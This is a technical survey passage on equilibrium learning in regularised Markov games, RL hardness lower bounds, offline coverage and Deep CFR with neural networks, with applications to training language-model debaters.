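The duality gap is exploitability measured in the regularised game. The function class $\mathcal Q$ must contain every backup the algorithm computes. $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures how well the data cover games in which one side follows the regularised equilibrium and the other deviates. Claire Chen and colleagues contrast their faster rate with a 2024 result by Ye and colleagues for single-step games, where the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Cutting the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data at the faster rate and 100 times as much at the slower one.

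However, the theorem also requires

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{4H^2\bigl(1+\eta^{-1}\log(1/\alpha)\bigr)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability that the reference strategies give to any move. Multiplying out gives $\eta+\log(1/\alpha)\le1/(4H^2)$, so the left side can be at most 1/4. But if a reference strategy ever allows two moves, $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ is at least 0.69. The condition can hold only when the reference never randomises, in which case the learner has to copy it. As stated, the theorem therefore covers no interesting game. The fast rate may still be correct, since the argument from squared errors does not obviously need this condition, but a proof would have to avoid it.

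Another of their results does not have this restriction. Computing the exact equilibrium at each step is expensive, so Claire Chen and colleagues also let the two sides improve against each other by repeated small updates that pull them back towards the reference. Their last strategies converge to the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game, without the averaging that is difficult for neural networks. After $T$ updates, the KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most

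$$\frac{36H^2\bigl(\eta+\log(1/\alpha)\bigr)^2}{T+1}.$$

Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 7 billion updates for one answer of 100 tokens, with $\eta=1$ and a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ for every token. Each exact update also changes the probability of every possible answer, and a network can only approximate that change.

*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies learners who collect their own data. The players sample from regularised best responses to optimistic payoff estimates. Their regret, measured against best responses in the regularised game, grows logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$, but in proportion to $\eta$. If all other factors were equal, the logarithmic bound after a million rounds would be about 14 at $\eta=1$, much better than the ordinary $\sqrt T$ bound of 1,000. At $\eta=693$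 it would be about 9,600, which is worse than the $\sqrt T$ bound.

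## Impossibility and hardness results

The guarantees so far assume more than a function class that contains the equilibrium values, and lower bounds help explain why. Some lower bounds show that no learner can succeed without a certain amount of play, however fast its computer. Others show that even with enough data, no fast algorithm can find a good strategy unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

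Theorists have proved most of these bounds for a single agent, but the bounds also hold for games. Any single-agent problem becomes a game if we add an opponent, Bob, whose moves change nothing. Alice's equilibrium strategy is then her optimal policy, and the exploitability of any pair of strategies is her shortfall from the best possible payoff. A method that solved every such game quickly would therefore solve the original problem just as quickly. This argument does not extend positive results to games, because a game may be harder when the opponent's moves matter.

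### How linear values can hide the best move

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that a learner can need exponentially many queries to a simulator, even if it can query any state and the optimal value of every action is exactly linear in $d$ known features. The number of queries is exponential in the smaller of $d$ and the episode length $H$. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) gives a simpler construction for learners without a simulator.

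It relies on the fact that $d$-dimensional space can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, though at most $d$ can be exactly perpendicular. Wang and colleagues give each of about $e^{d/288}$ moves a unit vector $v(a)$, and the inner product of any two of these vectors is at most 1/6 in absolute value. With $d = 10{,}000$ features, there are about $10^{15}$ moves.

Each move has a state named after it, and there is also a terminal state. If Alice is in state $a$ and plays a different move $c$, she normally reaches state $c$ with probability

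$$p=\langle v(a),v(c)\rangle+\tfrac13,$$

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise she lands in the terminal state. One secret move $a^*$ is best everywhere. From any other state $a$, it ends the episode and pays $\langle v(a),v(a^*)\rangle+1/3$. An ordinary move $c$ costs $p/3$, but gives her a chance $p$ of playing the secret move from state $c$. Its optimal value is therefore

$$p\Bigl(\langle v(c),v(a^*)\rangle+\tfrac13\Bigr)-\tfrac p3=\langle p\,v(c),\,v(a^*)\rangle.$$

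This is linear in the known features $p\,v(c)$, with $v(a^*)$ as the unknown weights. But the costs and probabilities of ordinary moves are the same whichever move is secret. Alice learns about the weights only if she plays $a^*$ or is still in play at the last step, where the rewards depend on $v(a^*)$. A blind guess at $a^*$ succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ tries. In a 50-step episode, her chance of reaching the last step is at most $2^{-49}$, or about one in $6\times10^{14}$. The best move in every state is worth at least 1/24 more than any other, so the difficulty does not come from tiny differences in value.

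This construction fails if Alice can reset to any state she has visited, because she can then retry each step until she survives it, which takes at most six tries on average. After about 300 tries she reaches the last step, where she can compute the secret vector from the rewards of $d$ moves with linearly independent features. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that polynomially many samples are enough with a full simulator when the best move is better than the others by a clear margin. They also give polynomial guarantees without a simulator, under extra conditions on how values or features vary across the states a policy visits.

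The older construction stays hard even with a full simulator because the secret move has no such lead near the end. The states form a tree, transitions are deterministic, and only the rewards at the last step are random. The secret move leads by at least 1/4 at the root, but this lead shrinks exponentially with depth, so the noise in the final rewards hides it. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári cite a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy that if those rewards were also deterministic, a learner could avoid choosing badly more than $d$ times over any number of episodes.

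### Fewer moves, and the limits on computing time

Both constructions need exponentially many moves. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that planning still takes a number of queries exponential in a small power of $d$ or $H$ when there are only about $\min(d^{1/4}, \sqrt H)$ moves. For a fixed number of moves $A$, deterministic transitions and random rewards, the paper also gives an upper bound on queries that is polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $\delta$ is the permitted shortfall. This quantity is $10^8$ for two moves, $d=100$ features, $H=10$ steps and $\delta=0.1$, but the exponent is 50,000 when the moves are the tokens of a 50,000-token vocabulary.

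Splitting a large choice into a series of smaller ones leaves fewer moves to choose from at each step. Sixteen yes-or-no decisions can pick a token from 50,000, for example, and 100 tokens can make up a message. But the learner then needs features that predict the value of half-finished choices. Weisz, Szepesvári and György point out that their lower bound rules out a general way to derive a small set of such features from the original ones. Writing a message token by token therefore removes the difficulty only if good features for unfinished messages happen to exist.

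More informative features reduce the number of samples needed but not necessarily the computing time. If the optimal values of states and of moves are both linear at every state, including unreachable ones, polynomially many samples are enough for any number of moves. (Weisz, Szepesvári and György credit this result to Du and colleagues, and show that it fails if linearity holds only at reachable states.) Yet *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems unless NP = RP, even with deterministic transitions. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast randomised solver, which few computer scientists believe.

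The proof turns a logical formula with at most one satisfying assignment into a decision problem whose optimal values are linear, so a fast learning algorithm would also solve such formulas quickly. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) notes that two actions and random rewards are enough for this result, and also gives an exponential lower bound.

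Completeness restores a polynomial number of samples, as in the theorem of Jin, Liu and Yu. It also helps with computation when there are few moves. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives a single-agent algorithm whose samples and running time are both at most

$$\left(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(A)}.$$

The algorithm uses exploration bonuses whose backups are linear, so adding them preserves completeness. The paper leaves open whether the exponential dependence on $A$ is necessary.

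| What is linear in $d$ known features (one agent) | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values of moves only, many moves | Exponential | Exponential |
| Optimal values of moves and states, everywhere | Polynomial | Not polynomial unless NP = RP, even with two moves |
| Optimal values of moves, with deterministic transitions and rewards | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Backups of all linear functions (completeness) | Polynomial | Polynomial for a fixed number of moves |

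### What recorded games cannot show

A learner with a fixed set of recorded games faces another statistical limit. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves this with a game in which Alice has two arguments and Bob has two replies. The entries are Alice's payoffs. The data contain any number of samples of three of the four combinations and none of the fourth.

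| | Bob's first reply | Bob's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first argument | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alice's second argument | Unrecorded: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is the first argument with the first reply if the missing payoff is 0, and the second argument with the second reply if it is 1. The data contain both combinations, so they cover the equilibrium in either case, but they do not determine which combination is the equilibrium. Suppose Alice uses her second argument with probability $p$ and Bob uses his first reply with probability $q$, both at least 1/2. Their exploitability is $1/4+(p-q)/4$ if the missing payoff is 0 and $1/4+(q-p)/4$ if it is 1. At least one of these is 1/4 or more, and the same bound holds for all other values of $p$ and $q$.

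The missing combination is a unilateral deviation, in which one player leaves the equilibrium and the other does not. Cui and Du show that covering all such deviations is enough to learn an equilibrium, and that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general, even if the players take turns. When the data cover these deviations, their tabular algorithm finds strategies with exploitability of order $\sqrt{C^*SABH^3/n}$ after $n$ recorded games, where $S$ is the number of states and $C^*$ is the largest ratio of how often a deviation reaches a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. They mention concurrent work by Zhong and colleagues that gives a provably efficient algorithm for linear games under a similar condition.

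Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to general function classes. For each policy, their algorithm keeps the value functions that fit the recorded games. It then computes the highest plausible payoff from any deviation and subtracts the lowest plausible payoff from the policy itself. With high probability, this difference is an upper bound on what a player could gain by deviating, up to the error of the function class. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest difference. The guarantee covers only deviations within the chosen policy class, and the algorithm must compare every policy in that class.

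This method can require less data on poor deviations, only enough to show that they are bad. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, each player has three moves and loses 0.25 by deviating from equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium pair makes up 90% of the data and each deviation 0.1%. Estimating every payoff to within 0.01 takes on the order of $10^7$ records, ignoring logarithms. But a few thousand records are enough to rule out the deviations, and then only the equilibrium payoff needs a precise estimate, which brings the total to the order of 11,000 records.

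### Signals that reveal too little

A learner who cannot observe the state may fail even if she can return to her earlier positions as often as she likes. In the earlier example of a 30-move code, the signals are identical, so she has about a billion codes to try. Returning to move 15 does not help, because she cannot tell whether the first 15 moves were right. In the general form of this example, there are $A$ moves at each of $H$ steps and only one sequence is rewarded, so no learner can reliably find that sequence in far fewer than $A^H$ episodes.

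The weakly revealing condition excludes such games, but the number of episodes needed still depends on how informative the signals are. About 6,000 episodes were enough with the earlier warning light, whose two probabilities differed by 0.2. The number of repetitions needed grows with the inverse square of that difference. At a difference of 0.02 the learner needs about 600,000 episodes, and below about 0.0005 testing each move takes at least as many episodes as trying every code, so the bound can be useless even when the condition holds.

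### Competing with the best strategy in hindsight

The regret argument from the first section requires each player to do nearly as well as her best fixed strategy in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. This can be infeasible in Markov games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that even computing a best response to one fixed, unknown opponent can be computationally hard if the opponent's strategy depends on earlier moves. The proof is based on learning parity with noise, which researchers conjecture has no polynomial-time algorithm.

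A game of this kind might have 100 rounds, with both players seeing a random bit in each. Bob has a secret list of rounds and tracks whether the number of ones in those rounds is odd or even. At the end he announces the answer, but lies 10% of the time, and Alice scores if she predicts his announcement. About 200 games contain enough information to identify his list, but there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists, and no known method finds the right one in polynomial time. If Bob's moves depended only on the current state, Alice would face an ordinary single-agent problem, which is easy when there are few states.

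*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best fixed Markov policy in hindsight is also statistically intractable if the learner sees only the opponent's actions. This holds even when the opponent switches between a limited number of Markov policies, because the policy in use acts like a hidden state. If the opponent reveals that policy, the learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes when either the number of opponent policies or the logarithm of the number of policies in the learner's benchmark is small. When both quantities are large, there is again an exponential lower bound. Achieving sublinear regret is also computationally hard in general, even in a very benign version of the problem.

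These results are compatible with the $\sqrt T$ regret of Bai, Jin and colleagues in extensive-form games, because that bound grows with the number of information sets. A Markov game with 10 states, two moves per player and 20 steps has more than $10^{30}$ histories, which a game tree must list separately. Alice can avoid the problem without such a list by aiming for a weaker benchmark, earning the value of the game on average, for which several of the earlier theorems give guarantees. In self-play, the learner can also choose how both sides learn, so neither has to withstand arbitrary opponents during training.

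### What resets and a good base model buy

A program that generates text can return to any prefix by loading it. Mhammedi and colleagues use this ability to estimate backups directly for general function classes. Their algorithm, SimGolf, returns to the same state and move many times and averages each candidate value function over the next states it observes. This reduces the variance that would otherwise require a helper class, so realizability and low coverability are enough.

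Transitions in debate have no such variance, but resets still let a trainer collect many continuations of an informative exchange. SimGolf is computationally inefficient, but Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, which combines recursive search with learned values. RVFS requires a stronger form of coverability. It also requires either the best move to be clearly better than the others or the function class to contain the value function of every policy.

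Training a language model usually starts from a base model that already writes sensible text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how far this reduces computation. A model receives a prompt $x$, writes a response $y$ and gets a reward, with a KL penalty relative to the base model $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$. They measure the quality of the base model by

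$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty. This is roughly the number of responses one must sample before a good one appears by chance.

The amount of reward data need not depend on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. If policies are linear in $d$ features before the softmax, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards are enough, or $10^6$ for 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$. But nobody knows how to run the algorithm behind that bound in polynomial time. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that any algorithm that reaches the responses by sampling from models needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least order

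$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\,e^{\eta}\}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, where a small $\eta$ again means a strong penalty. For the earlier message with a base probability of $2^{-100}$, this quantity is about $7\times10^{29}$ at $\eta=139$, where the penalised optimum sends the message 55% of the time.

The same paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly matches the bound and runs in time polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the amount of data. It uses extra sampling from the base model to narrow the search to a manageable set of responses. Changing only the training objective cannot achieve similar guarantees in polynomial time.

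Exploring one token at a time can do much better. If the base model gives each correct token of that message a probability of 1/2, the ratio for the whole message can reach $2^{100}$, but the ratio for a single token is at most 2. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi show that resets to partial responses can replace the whole-message ratio with the single-token ratio under additional assumptions, including that the optimal regularised values of partial responses are linear in known features. Splitting a move into binary choices would require the same kind of features.

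*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) extends resets to games, studying learners that can return to states they have visited. It gives each player her own features, much as Cui and colleagues do. In a version where the learner can start from any state, the learner first selects state-move pairs whose features cover all directions. Working backwards from the last step, it then samples what follows each pair while the other players use their current strategies, fits a linear value function and shifts probability towards the better moves.

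The results on base models concern one model and a fixed reward. Their lower bound also applies to games, since this setting is equivalent to a game in which the opponent's actions have no effect. The upper bound does not extend to games as easily, because Alice's best response changes whenever Bob's strategy does, and the base model would have to cover all the responses needed during training. For example, a model that argues well in ordinary exchanges may almost never write the one objection that defeats a new kind of argument.

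### Which obstacles debate has

The exponential bounds for linear values come from worst-case constructions that do not resemble debate. In those problems, the learner does not know where the secret move leads or what payoff it gives until she tries it. A debate trainer has to learn only the judge. Suppose the judge's probability of siding with Alice is linear in $d$ known features of the finished transcript. If the trainer collects on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ verdicts on transcripts whose features cover all directions, she can estimate this probability to within $\varepsilon$ on every transcript. An equilibrium for the estimated judge has an exploitability of at most $2\varepsilon$ with the real one, because no strategy pair's payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes about $10^6$ verdicts before constants. This approach assumes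 nothing about the values of unfinished debates, but it requires the judge's probability to be linear in the features on every transcript, including those that no debater would write.

Finding an argument, like finding a proof, is often much harder than checking it, so the remaining computation can be intractable even when the debaters know the judge perfectly. The $\sqrt N$ bound for best-response oracles is less relevant here because it concerns arbitrary payoffs, but the link to logical formulas applies to any debate whose rules allow such a formula as the question. Worst-case hardness does not show that typical questions are hard, but it does mean that a general guarantee of fast convergence would need an assumption about the questions, the judge or the base model.

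Missing deviations are also a problem when training debaters on recorded debates, because transcripts of good debaters contain few refutations of bad arguments. Self-play can fill some of these gaps if the trainer can still consult the judge. Human judges need time for each new verdict, and a learned judge has the same gaps as the verdicts used to train it.

Uninformative signals matter less when the trainer can read both sides' evidence, although a debater with private evidence may still face them during play. Debate opponents normally have long memories, since a reply can depend on anything said earlier. Treating the whole transcript as the state makes these opponents Markov, but it creates a state for every transcript, so computing a best response can remain as hard as before. A trained debater's exploitability is defined by such a best response, so failing to find one is weak evidence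 that the debater is safe.

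## Guarantees when regression or a neural network replaces the table

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) computes an approximate equilibrium by running a small learner at every information set. These learners normally store their regrets in a table, but a regression model or a neural network can predict the regrets instead. Theorems for this case bound exploitability in terms of prediction error, and the bounds still grow with the number of information sets. Researchers have separately studied when gradient training of two opposing networks reaches an equilibrium.

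### One learner at every information set

In each round, CFR computes the counterfactual value of every move under both players' current strategies. The regret for a move is its counterfactual value minus that of the current strategy at the same information set, and the learner adds up these regrets over the rounds. It then usually picks its next strategy by regret matching, which plays each move in proportion to its total regret and ignores moves whose total is negative. If $R^t(I,a)$ is the total regret for move $a$ at information set $I$ after $t$ rounds, the next strategy is

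$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max\{R^t(I,a),0\}}{\sum_{a'}\max\{R^t(I,a'),0\}}.$$

If no total is positive, any strategy will do.

In the earlier betting game, Alice can bluff or give up when she has a weak hand. She loses 1 if she gives up. If Bob calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns her $1-3c$ on average. She gets a weak hand half the time, so her counterfactual values are half of these payoffs. Both players start by choosing each of their actions with equal probability.

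| Round | Bob calls with probability | Alice bluffs with probability | Value of bluffing | Value of giving up | Total regrets afterwards (bluff, give up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 1/8, −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/8, 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4, 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −3/4, 1/2 |

After round 2, Alice's regrets are 1/8 for bluffing and 3/8 for not bluffing, so she bluffs with probability 1/4 in round 3. The strategies keep changing from round to round, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which Alice bluffs with probability 1/3 and Bob calls with probability 2/3.

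Brown, Lerer and colleagues summarise why this works in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019). A player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her information sets, and regret matching keeps each of these below $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the payoff range and $A$ the number of moves. With $X$ information sets, total regret is therefore at most $X\Delta\sqrt{AT}$. CFR usually converges much faster than this bound guarantees.

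### Predicting regrets from features

Regression CFR replaces the stored regret totals with a function that predicts each total from features of the information set and move, and the player applies regret matching to the predictions. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) proves bounds for this method and for variants that turn regrets into probabilities differently. Regret matching sets negative regrets to zero, as a ReLU does with negative inputs. A softmax policy instead plays each move with probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is the move's regret and a lower temperature $\tau$ favours high-regret moves more strongly.

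If payoffs lie between $-U$ and $U$, the average regret of the ReLU version after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{X}{T}\sqrt{4U^2T(A-1)+2UE}.$$

Here $E$ measures the approximation error. At each information set, one adds up the absolute errors in the positive regrets over all moves and rounds and doubles the result. $E$ is the largest of these numbers. For softmax, the bound is

$$X\left(\frac{\tau\ln A+2UE'}{T}+\frac{2U^2}{\tau}\right),$$

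where $E'$ is the largest total difference, at any information set, between the softmax probabilities from the true regrets and those from the predictions. The number of moves enters only through its logarithm, but $X$ multiplies both bounds.

If the error in the total regrets stays fixed, $E$ grows like $T$ and its contribution to the average shrinks toward zero like $1/\sqrt T$. But if the predictions are off by a fixed $\delta$ per round, the totals are off by $\delta k$ after $k$ rounds, $E$ is about $\delta T^2$, and the bound levels off at $X\sqrt{2U\delta}$. With $U=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is 0.14 per information set. For Leduc poker, a small research game with six cards and 936 information sets, the two players' bounds add up to about 132, but exploitability can't exceed 2 with these payoffs.

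D'Orazio and colleagues tested both kinds of policy in Leduc and two versions of goofspiel, a bidding game. In the goofspiel versions, which had 2,124 and 3,608 information sets, players did not see each other's bids. To generate features, the researchers randomly sorted the information sets into ten buckets and repeated this a chosen number of times. Each partition added ten features, so the number of partitions controlled the approximation error. A linear model for each player and move predicted regrets from these features. More partitions reduced both prediction error and exploitability.

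In Leduc with 30 or 40 partitions, every softmax setting had lower average exploitability after 100,000 rounds than every ReLU-like setting. The best softmax setting also did best with 60 or 90 partitions in the larger goofspiel game, where the order of the prize cards was random. It had no such advantage in the other goofspiel game, or when there were many partitions and the error was small.

A plausible reason is that a small error can reverse a ReLU policy. If the true regrets of two moves are 0.1 and −0.1, the policy should always play the first move, but if the predicted regrets are −0.1 and 0.1, it always plays the second. The same error changes a softmax policy with $\tau=1$ much less, lowering the probability of the first move from 55% to 45%. When predictions are accurate, however, ReLU has the advantage of giving bad moves zero probability.

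These experiments isolate the effect of the policy's form, but they do not test it at scale. The algorithm computed regrets at every information set in each round and stored the average strategies exactly in a table. At 40 partitions, each linear model had 400 weights, which is a small saving in a game with 936 information sets.

### Deep CFR

Deep CFR, the method of Brown and colleagues, avoids both the full sweep of the tree and the hand-made features. Each round works as follows:

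1. The learner makes $K$ partial traversals of the game for one player, say Alice. On her turns it follows every move. On Bob's turns and at chance events, it follows one sampled move. Both players use regret matching on the outputs of their advantage networks.
2. At each of Alice's information sets along the way, the learner compares the payoff it found after each move with the average payoff under her current strategy. It stores these differences, called advantages, in her advantage memory. At Bob's information sets it stores his current move probabilities in a strategy memory.
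3. The learner trains a new advantage network for Alice, starting from random weights, to predict the stored advantages with the smallest squared error.
4. It repeats these steps for Bob.

After the last round, the learner trains one more network on the strategy memory. This network approximates the average strategy, and the learner uses it to play. The experiments weighted later rounds more heavily in both kinds of training. When a memory was full, the learner used reservoir sampling to keep a random sample of all the data collected for it.

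In the earlier example where Alice never bluffed for 1,000 hands and then always bluffed for another 1,000, Bob's regression estimated the value of calling at −2/3 per bet, which misled him. Deep CFR fits the same kind of average, but this average is correct for regret matching. Folding costs 1 per bet, so calling is better by 1/3 per bet. Alice bet in 1,500 of the 2,000 hands, so the difference is 1/4 per hand, which equals the difference in counterfactual value against her average bluffing rate of 1/2. Periods in which she bets more often supply more data, so the samples have the right weights without any correction. Dividing all regrets at an information set by the number of visits doesn't change the strategy, because regret matching depends only on their ratios.

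### What the convergence theorem assumes

Let $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ be the most by which a network's mean squared error on its memory exceeds the lowest error that any function could achieve. If the memories are large enough, the theorem of Brown and colleagues bounds a player's total regret, with probability at least $1-\rho$, by

$$\left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\right)\Delta X\sqrt{AT}+4TX\sqrt{A\Delta\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}.$$

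The first term accounts for learning from $T$ rounds of sampled traversals, and more traversals per round reduce it only slightly. Divided by $T$, it goes to zero as training continues. The second term comes from the network's error and leaves an average regret of up to $4X\sqrt{A\Delta\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ however long training lasts.

The number of information sets therefore multiplies both terms. Suppose $X=10^9$, $A=3$ and $\Delta=1$. Bringing the first term below 0.1 per round takes about $3\times10^{20}$ rounds, and bringing the second below 0.1 requires an excess error below about $2\times10^{-22}$. For Alice's opening message in a debate, with $10^{465}$ unfinished messages and 50,000 tokens to choose from at each, the excess error would have to be below about $10^{-938}$.

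Even this dependence on the training error looks too optimistic, because the loss is a squared error but one line of the proof uses it to bound an error that is not squared. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality repairs the step but replaces $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ with $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$, so the regret bound falls only with the fourth root of the excess loss. In the example with $10^9$ information sets, the required error drops from $2\times10^{-22}$ to about $4\times10^{-44}$.

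The theorem also assumes that the memory never fills up, which the proof ensures by allowing room for $KXT$ samples. With 10,000 traversals per round and $10^9$ information sets, that is $10^{13}$ samples for a single round, while the experiments had room for 40 million. This overestimates the room needed, since a traversal visits only part of the tree, but the proof does not cover full memories. It also does not cover the heavier weighting of later rounds or the error of the final average-strategy network.

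### Results in poker

The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. In flop hold'em, a shortened form of two-player Texas hold'em with more than $10^9$ information sets, a network with 98,948 weights reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, or \$3.70 if the big blind is \$100. The older approach, which groups similar situations and solves the smaller game with a table, did about equally well with 3.6 million groups but relied on expert knowledge of poker. Neural fictitious self-play, the leading earlier method with networks, reached 47 thousandths.

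Brown and colleagues also tested Deep CFR on full limit hold'em, which has more than $10^{14}$ information sets. Deep CFR lost by 11 thousandths of a big blind per game to a table-based strategy with 330 million groups, roughly the size the program Polaris used against human professionals in 2007. This was a strong result in 2019, but a narrow loss to one opponent does not limit how much a best response could win against it.

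The effects of changing the training procedure fit the two terms of the theorem. Fewer traversals per round slowed convergence without changing the final exploitability, while fewer network training steps raised the final exploitability without changing the speed of convergence. Continuing to train the previous round's network, instead of starting from random weights each round, made the final exploitability about 50% higher. Brown and colleagues suspect that the reused network gets stuck in a poor local minimum as its targets change.

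### Why a small training error is not enough

Training error is an average over sampled positions, whereas an opponent playing a best response seeks out the positions where the error is largest. Suppose a network is right in all but one of a million equally common positions and wrong by 1 in the other. Its mean squared error is $10^{-6}$, but an opponent who can steer every game to that position may still gain the full 1.

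The factor $X$ in the theorem accounts for this possibility. A bound on the average error does not show where the error lies, so the proof multiplies the bound by the number of positions. A bound on the largest error would avoid this factor. If no move at any information set had an average advantage above $e$ over the strategies played, average regret would be at most $He$, because a player makes at most $H$ decisions in a game. With $H=10$ and $e=0.01$, this bound is 0.1, whatever the size of the tree. But checking a sample of positions cannot establish that the condition holds at every information set.

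With a table, CFR corrects such weaknesses. Suppose Alice has no good reply to one of Bob's moves because he never plays it. When the learner traverses the game for Bob, it tries all his moves, and his regret for not playing this one grows. He starts to play it, so Alice's traversals reach her weak position and she learns a reply. In Deep CFR, this works only if Bob's network predicts a high advantage for the move, even though the move may account for a tiny share of his memory.

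The mechanism also depends on trying every move, which is impossible with text. Even in the board game Stratego, whose tree has about $10^{535}$ positions, Mingyang Liu and colleagues calculate that one such traversal would visit more than $10^{200}$ information sets. A single game visits at most 4,000. In a debate, following every token Alice might write produces $10^{470}$ branches by the end of her first 100-token message. A learner can instead follow one sampled path and divide the observed payoff by the probability of sampling that path, but for a message with probability $2^{-100}$ this multiplies the payoff by about $10^{30}$, producing targets that no network could easily fit.

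### When gradient training of two networks converges

The theorem for Deep CFR takes the training error as given and doesn't show that gradient descent can make it small. This is harder to achieve when two networks train directly against each other. Finding the best weights for a single network is already intractable in the worst case, and this hardness carries over to games. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, add that an equilibrium over network weights may not exist. For example, if each network must choose one message without randomizing, and Bob wins by matching Alice's, then whoever is losing can always win by switching messages.

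Gradient methods can fail even when an equilibrium exists. Suppose Alice controls a number $\theta$, Bob controls $\phi$, and Alice pays Bob $\theta\phi$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, for a total of 64% after 100 steps. Adding penalties of $0.05\theta^2$ for Alice and $0.05\phi^2$ for Bob makes the distance shrink by about 0.5% per step instead.

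Some games that look irregular as functions of the networks' weights have a simple structure as functions of the networks' outputs. A game is hidden convex-concave if the payoff is convex in the minimising network's output and concave in the maximising network's output. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that if the hidden game is strictly convex-concave, ordinary gradient descent-ascent typically converges to its equilibrium. Without strictness, it may not converge to any equilibrium, but standard regularisation makes it converge to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game.

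Such results require that changes in the weights continue to affect the outputs. If a player's probability of bluffing is a sigmoid function of one weight, then at a probability of 0.9999 a small change in the weight changes the probability by only about 0.0001 times that amount. Learning nearly stops, even if bluffing is a mistake. In a larger network, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights measures this effect in the output direction that is hardest to change.

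Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that very wide two-layer networks can avoid the problem. With suitable random initial weights, the smallest singular value is probably well above zero at the start, and it stays well above zero within a certain distance of those weights. In that region, the gradient is small only near equilibrium, so training makes steady progress. They then prove that the training path is short enough to stay inside the region. This requires the players to update alternately, since simultaneous updates may diverge.

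The paper also studies the reverse problem, where the weights are random and fixed and the players choose the inputs. In the table, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The parameter $\mu$ measures how strongly convex each player's own term is.

| | Players train the weights | Players choose the inputs |
|---|---|---|
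| Hidden game | A strongly convex term for each player, plus a bilinear interaction | Bilinear interaction with a small quadratic penalty for each player |
| Width | $d_1$ of order at least $\mu^2n^3/d_0$, ignoring logarithms | $d_1\ge256\max(d_0,d_2)$ |
| Initial weights | Gaussian, with the product of the two layers' standard deviations at most of order $1/\sqrt{d_0d_1}$ | Gaussian, with standard deviations that shrink with width and with the strength of the interaction |
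| Steps to accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

With 10,000 training examples, 1,000 inputs and $\mu=1$, the first result requires about $10^9$ hidden units, ignoring constant factors. Comparable results for training a single network require a width proportional to $n$ rather than $n^3$. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, varied training data and the existence of an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that practical networks are usually deep and have a fixed width.

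One stated motivation is debate between language models, but a debate does not have the form the theorem requires. Suppose Alice wins only if she makes two good moves in a row, which her network does with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Her payoff $p_1p_2$ is neither convex nor concave in these outputs. Sequence-form probabilities would make the payoff bilinear, but the network would then need one output for every entry of the table. The theorem's networks also output unrestricted numbers, and converting these to probabilities with a softmax would generally destroy the convexity.

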